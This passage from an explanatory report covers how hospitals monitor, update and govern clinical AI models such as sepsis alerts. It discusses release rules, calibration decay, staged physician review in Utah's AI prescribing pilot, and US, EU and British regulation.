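The number of patients needed is one likely obstacle to permanent randomisation. If an alert lowers deaths from sepsis from 20% to 17% and a hospital group withholds it from a random 10% of patients, the group would need about 15,000 patients with sepsis to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. That is more than twice as many as in the TREWS mortality analysis, and detecting that the benefit had shrunk by half would take even more. Time to antibiotics is a practical early signal because detecting a difference like the one in Thailand, 68% against 60%, takes only about 560 patients per group if the hospital randomises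 individuals. The hospital would also need to track how many patients receive antibiotics they don't need.

Repeating a full trial for every new version is rarely practical either. *Just Trial Once* (2025) studies how to apply evidence from one randomised trial to later versions of a model. It assumes that a model affects patients only through its output for each patient and its overall performance, which is included because doctors may respond differently to a model they trust. A new version that gives the same output for most patients and performs at least as well should then need much less new evidence than one that changes many decisions. The assumption would fail if an update also changed how the alert appears on the screen.

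## Acting on alarms: updates, human oversight and regulation

An alarm is only a sign that something has changed. Staff still have to find out what changed and decide whether to keep the policy running while they investigate.

### From alarm to decision

Suppose a sepsis alert normally fires for 50 of every 1,000 patients, and one week it fires for 90. Staff should first rule out a data fault, which is quick to check for and can look like almost any other problem. They can compare a few patients' inputs with the original records to see whether a laboratory has changed its units, a field has gone blank, results are arriving late or the supplier has changed the software. If temperatures have started to arrive in Fahrenheit, retraining would only build the mistake into the next version.

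If the inputs are right, staff should split the alerts by ward, device, age and route of admission to look for the affected group. For example, alerts might have risen from 5 to 40 on a ward with 100 of the 1,000 patients, and from 45 to 50 in the rest of the hospital. The hospital can then act on that ward and leave the alert running elsewhere.

| Response | When it fits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
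| Restrict use to unaffected patients | The trouble comes from one ward, device or type of patient | Other affected groups go unnoticed |
| Recalibrate the predicted risks | The model still ranks patients well, but its risks are too high or too low | The old alert threshold now gives a different number of alerts |
| Retrain on recent records | The relation between inputs and outcome has changed | New errors, and a long wait for outcomes |
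| Roll back to the previous version | The trouble began with an update | The old version may not suit today's patients |
| Switch off | The possible harm is serious and nobody knows the cause | Staff may be out of practice at working without the policy |

Recalibration is the mildest repair to a risk predictor. It usually fits just two numbers, a and b, to recent outcomes:

log-odds(new risk) = a + b × log-odds(old risk)

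This needs far fewer patients than retraining. If b is positive, it leaves the order of the patients unchanged, so it can't help a model that has started to rank them badly.

A hospital can switch a policy off before it knows what caused the alarm. Suppose an investigation will take two weeks. In that time, leaving the policy on will cause four deaths if the alarm is real, and switching it off will cause one if the alarm is false. Switching off is the better choice whenever the chance that the alarm is real exceeds 20%, since 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 × 1. In practice these numbers will be rough guesses, but they are much easier to make in advance than on the night of the alarm.

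A treatment policy needs a plan for patients partway through treatment. If a hospital switches off a vasopressor policy, doctors should take over from each patient's current dose and change it gradually, because a sudden change is itself a hazard.

### When the update does the harm

An updated model can be better on average and still hurt patients. Suppose a sepsis alert misses 100 of 1,000 cases and its replacement misses 80, but 50 of those 80 are patients the old version would have caught. Nurses who have learned which patients the old alert tends to miss will not be watching for these 50.

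*AEGIS*, whose drift score appeared earlier, is mainly a set of rules for deciding whether to release an update. It compares each retrained model with limits set in advance, using a fixed test set that never enters the training data. In the sepsis demonstration, this set contained 4,067 patients. The rules apply in order:

1. Reject the update if its sensitivity is below 65%.
2. Send it to clinicians for review if its sensitivity is below 66%, its specificity is below 60%, or its sensitivity is more than 1.5 points below the original model's 72.3%.
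3. Approve it with conditions if the newest patients differ moderately from the reference patients.
4. Otherwise, approve it.

A separate alarm covers the model already in use, so AEGIS can approve an update while warning about the current model. The team tested the rules on a series of updates, most designed to trigger a particular decision.

| Update | Data added | Sensitivity | Specificity | Decision |
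|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Same hospital | 75.3% | 92.9% | Approve |
| 6 | A second hospital | 80.9% | 88.1% | Approve with conditions |
| 7 | Clean test batch, contaminated training data | 70.2% | 95.0% | Clinical review |
| 8 | 100 patients with severely distorted inputs | 69.7% | 95.6% | Approve, with alarm |
| 9 | Clean recovery batch | 82.4% | 85.6% | Approve |
| 10 | 25,000 records with corrupted inputs and outcomes | 42.8% | 99.9% | Reject, with alarm |

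The last row gives a good reason to set limits on sensitivity in advance. AUROC fell only slightly, from 0.919 to 0.912, while the share of sepsis cases the model caught fell from four-fifths to less than half, so a hospital that checked only AUROC could have released the model.

The table also shows weaknesses in the rules. AEGIS approved update 8 but sent update 7 for review, even though update 8 was less sensitive. Without the separate alarm, the rules would have sent update 8 for review too, according to the team's comparison of simpler versions. The limits also do little to control false alarms. Update 9 passed despite wrongly flagging 14.4% of patients without sepsis, about twice the original model's 6.7%. An update that wrongly flagged 39%, which would be unacceptable on any ward, could also have passed.

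A second demonstration, on software that outlines brain tumours in scans, shows a drawback of a fixed test set. The score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the outline overlaps with an expert's. AEGIS released update 7 with a score of 0.742 on the fixed set, then rejected the next five updates because they scored between 0.698 and 0.723. But on each newest batch of patients, scores rose from 0.892 for update 7 to 0.931 for update 11. The later batches may have been easier. If the patients had changed for good, though, the rule would have kept an outdated model in use to protect performance on patients the hospital no longer sees. Alongside the fixed test, hospitals should run the released model and the candidate on the same recent batch to see which does better on current patients.

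The AEGIS team says these results show how the governance rules behave and are not a clinical evaluation. The limits are illustrative, and the sepsis model summarises each patient's whole stay in intensive care. One of its most influential inputs was the length of that stay, which is unknown until the patient leaves. The demonstrations are therefore reasonable evidence that software can apply such rules consistently, but they do not show whether patients would be safer. The team also warns that overall scores may miss data poisoning that harms only one group of patients.

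### Four systems that nobody updated

Hospitals often have no such rules, and some models run for years without a change. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. Each system made between 68,000 and 1.24 million predictions, and the models and thresholds stayed the same throughout.

The study tracked AUROC and the calibration slope, which is b in the recalibration formula. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means the predicted risks are too extreme.

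| System | AUROC: validation, first 6 months, later | Calibration slope: validation, first 6 months, later |
|---|---|---|
| A: deterioration on wards | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| B: sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| C: outpatient diagnosis | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| D: 30-day risk from scans | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

System A's later intercept, a, was −0.36. If both numbers come from the same fit, a patient with a predicted risk of 80% had an actual risk of about 65%, and one with a predicted risk of 5% had an actual risk of about 8%. Recalibration could correct these predictions, but it wouldn't restore the lost AUROC.

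Kopanitsa concludes that calibration fails before ranking does. This is convincing for systems A and B, but system D lost 0.03 of AUROC in its first six months, while its calibration slope was still statistically compatible with 1.

Missing inputs and late data were much more strongly associated with worse calibration than changes in patient demographics were. In system A, the standardised association with calibration slope was −0.42 for missing inputs, −0.35 for late data and −0.05 for demographics. Both warning signs are available immediately, while outcomes took up to eight weeks for system C. But the pooled analysis had at most 96 monthly data points, and measures that all worsen over two years tend to correlate whatever the cause. The analysis adjusted for time, but this only partly solves the problem.

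Successful interventions may also explain part of the decline. Ward teams acted on the scores from systems A and B, and if they prevented some of the predicted events, the models would look overconfident for the same reason that a good sepsis alert can look inaccurate. Outcome rates hardly varied (8.7% to 9.1% for system A), which is evidence against a large effect. Kopanitsa acknowledges the problem but doesn't correct for it.

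The study also excluded any system whose owners had retrained it or changed its threshold. This makes the decline easier to interpret, but it means the study can't show how well these responses to decay work. Kopanitsa proposes that hospitals investigate missing and late data at once, adjust or suspend the model if necessary, and later use outcomes to check whether they were right. This is sensible even if the associations turn out not to be causal, because a hospital should want to repair a broken data feed anyway.

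### Whose job is it?

In many hospitals, nobody is clearly responsible for this work. Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025), in *Managing a “responsibility vacuum” in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*, interviewed 21 people, mostly in the United States, including clinicians, computer scientists, lawyers and specialists in clinical data. Nearly all knew that models decay, but none described a well-resourced, structured plan for maintaining them.

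A chief medical informatics officer at a major academic centre said that the centre had monitored nothing about five years earlier, then started with one check a year. Another interviewee had worked at an institution where the laboratory system produced wrong results for six months before a researcher happened to notice. The system was not AI, but any model that used those results would have received six months of bad inputs.

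Interviewees tended to place the responsibility on others. One machine learning researcher thought that deployment was outside a researcher's role and that hospital IT departments were too busy with old software. A legal expert compared relying on the doctor as the final check to sending every player off a football pitch except the goalkeeper. The most practical proposal came from laboratory medicine, where American rules require each hospital laboratory to name a director who is responsible for its tests, including those already validated by another institution.

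Owens and colleagues also argue that institutions benefit from not knowing about failures, since ignorance can protect them from liability. The incentive is plausible, but 21 interviews can't show that it explains the lack of monitoring. Several interviewees described more ordinary causes, such as overloaded departments and trained engineers who leave for better pay. The researchers recruited some participants through personal contacts, so the study is better evidence of how monitoring fails than of how often it fails.

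### Utah's prescribing pilot

When an AI acts without a doctor's sign-off, human review has to catch the mistakes a doctor at the point of care would have caught. Utah's acne pilot, which began in October 2026, reduces this review in stages. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes the pilot, in which an AI from Nolla Health can issue new prescriptions from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterwards for the next 400, and then checks a weekly sample.

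The first stage can prevent harm because the physician sees the prescription before the patient gets it. The later stages can only discover harm and limit its spread. If reviewers recognise every serious error, the chance that they see at least one is as follows.

| True rate of serious errors | In the first 100 patients | In the first 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
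| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |

The pilot is therefore very likely to expose an AI that is wrong in 1 in 100 patients, but will probably miss one that is wrong in 1 in 1,000. If reviewers find no errors in 500 patients, the rule of three means the true error rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 1.2% if they notice only half of the errors. Some topical acne drugs are unsuitable in pregnancy, and if only 10 of the 500 patients are pregnant, the error rate among pregnant patients could be as high as 26% even if reviewers find no errors in those 10.

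The size of the weekly sample affects how soon reviewers see an error. If physicians check a random 2% of prescriptions, about 148 patients will receive a seriously wrong one before there is a 95% chance that reviewers have seen even one of these errors, because 0.98¹⁴⁸ ≈ 0.05. The error rate doesn't change this number, only how long it takes to reach it. At 1,000 prescriptions a week, that would be about 15 weeks if 1 in 100 prescriptions were seriously wrong, and nearly three years if 1 in 1,000 were. Checking 10% of prescriptions would reduce the number of patients to about 28. Patients' complaints would reveal some errors sooner, such as those that cause a bad rash, but a patient whose "acne" is really another disease may not know to complain.

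A programme like this needs a pass mark as well as a patient count. If the pass mark were at most one serious error in 100 patients, an AI with a true serious-error rate of 3% would still pass 19% of the time. Many side effects take weeks to appear, so a busy service could also finish a stage before its first patients had reported any.

This seems a reasonable risk for acne creams. The short list limits how much damage one prescription can do, which protects patients better than any affordable amount of review. The same review schedule would be far too weak for vasopressors or insulin, where an error in 1 in 1,000 patients could cause deaths. Utah also lets another company's AI renew nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions, and the right amount of review for those depends on the drug.

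### Binding rules and proposals

American, European and British rules on updates and monitoring differ greatly in legal force.

| Rule or document | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| American guidance on change-control plans | Final since August 2025, not binding |
| American draft guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime | Draft since January 2025 |
| American discussion paper on generative AI devices | Request for comments, no change in policy |
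| EU Medical Devices Regulation | Binding and in application |
| EU AI Act | Binding law, with later start dates for AI in medical devices |
| British post-market surveillance regulations | Binding since June 2025 |

The FDA's change-control plans are the closest American equivalent to the AEGIS rules. A manufacturer describes in advance which changes it wants to make and how it will test them. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, changes within it need no new submission. A plan for a sepsis alert might allow yearly retraining if sensitivity on a fixed test set stays above 80%, but not cover extending the alert to children. The FDA accepted the first such plans in 2020, years before Congress authorised them, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

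US reporting rules are poorly suited to detecting performance decay, because manufacturers have to report adverse events and a gradual loss of accuracy does not count as one. AEGIS cites a review by Babic and colleagues of 943 reports on 823 AI devices, which for this reason judged the reporting system insufficient for assessing the devices' safety. The 2025 draft guidance would not solve this problem. As one commenter quoted by RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, pointed out, it encourages monitoring after sale but does not require it.

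In August 2026, the FDA opened a consultation with its paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is explicitly not guidance, and it leaves open whether its ideas would need new legal powers. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarizes it in detail. The proposed measure of risk combines how independently the software acts with how serious an error would be. On that scale, Utah's pilot is high on independence and fairly low on severity, because its list of drugs is short.

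The FDA also suggests evaluating such devices somewhat as medicine evaluates doctors, with tests of knowledge and safe behaviour followed by evidence from clinical settings. After release, manufacturers might periodically repeat the tests, look for drift and have clinicians review samples. The agency wants advice on how manufacturers should detect changes that another company makes to the underlying language model. The private test cases suggested earlier for hospitals would be a good start.

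All of this concerns future products, since no medical device on the market used generative AI in a regulated way when MedTech Dive reported on the consultation. Formal rules may take a while. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists finishing the 2025 draft and writing a first draft on generative AI among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The 2025 draft has already been pending for almost two years.

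The EU imposes stricter duties. Its Medical Devices Regulation already obliges manufacturers to monitor their devices in use. Article 15 of the AI Act adds that high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, must be accurate, robust and secure throughout their lives. It specifically covers data poisoning, inputs designed to cause errors, and feedback loops in systems that keep learning. As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these duties to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to as late as August 2028.

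Article 43(4) of the AI Act also lets some systems change without a new assessment if their makers documented the changes beforehand. This resembles an American change-control plan, but AEGIS notes that the EU has no full equivalent and that it remains unclear which changes count as substantial.

In Great Britain, regulations in force since 16 June 2025 require manufacturers of medical devices, including software that counts as a medical device, to monitor their products after sale and report serious incidents. The British regulator, the MHRA, also set up a national commission in September 2025 to recommend rules for AI in healthcare, but its recommendations have no legal force of their own.

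### Disagreements over the American proposals

The FDA's discussion paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and they conflict most sharply over responsibility. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups want developers, which they say are best placed to evaluate these devices, to be accountable for their safety and performance. An earlier consultation on AI devices in real use produced a similar split. MedTech Dive describes patients who wanted stronger reporting, medical groups who thought it was the manufacturers' job, and device companies who opposed new requirements.

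As the providers rightly say, only a developer can fully investigate a model or explain what changed in an update. But if missing and late data cause much of the decay, as Kopanitsa's study suggests, some of the faults will be in the hospital's systems, where the developer cannot see or fix them. A workable division would make developers responsible for the model and its updates, and hospitals responsible for the data that reach it and for how staff respond. Each would also have to tell the other about changes.

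Commenters also disagree about whether existing law is enough. *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI* (Al-Faruque, 2025) reports that the manufacturers' association AdvaMed thought it was, while the American College of Radiology wanted the FDA to update its approval pathways. According to the trade magazine 24x7, the American Hospital Association cautioned against an entirely new structure for monitoring and suggested that manufacturers submit detailed monitoring plans within the current one.

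The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) objects to treating software as riskier just because patients use it directly. It argues that the risk depends on what happens between the output and the medical decision, and asks for worked examples so that companies and reviewers classify devices in the same way. The request for examples is reasonable, but direct use does make software riskier in many cases, because a patient who follows advice alone has no clinician to catch a mistake.

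The FDA's most consequential idea is to accept more uncertainty before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) points out that the agency has offered this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it. The reluctance seems justified for high-risk uses. Monitoring can replace evidence from before release only if it would find a dangerous fault before many patients were harmed. A manufacturer should have to show this by stating how many cases clinicians will review, what error rate they could detect, and how many patients would be exposed before the fault was detected.
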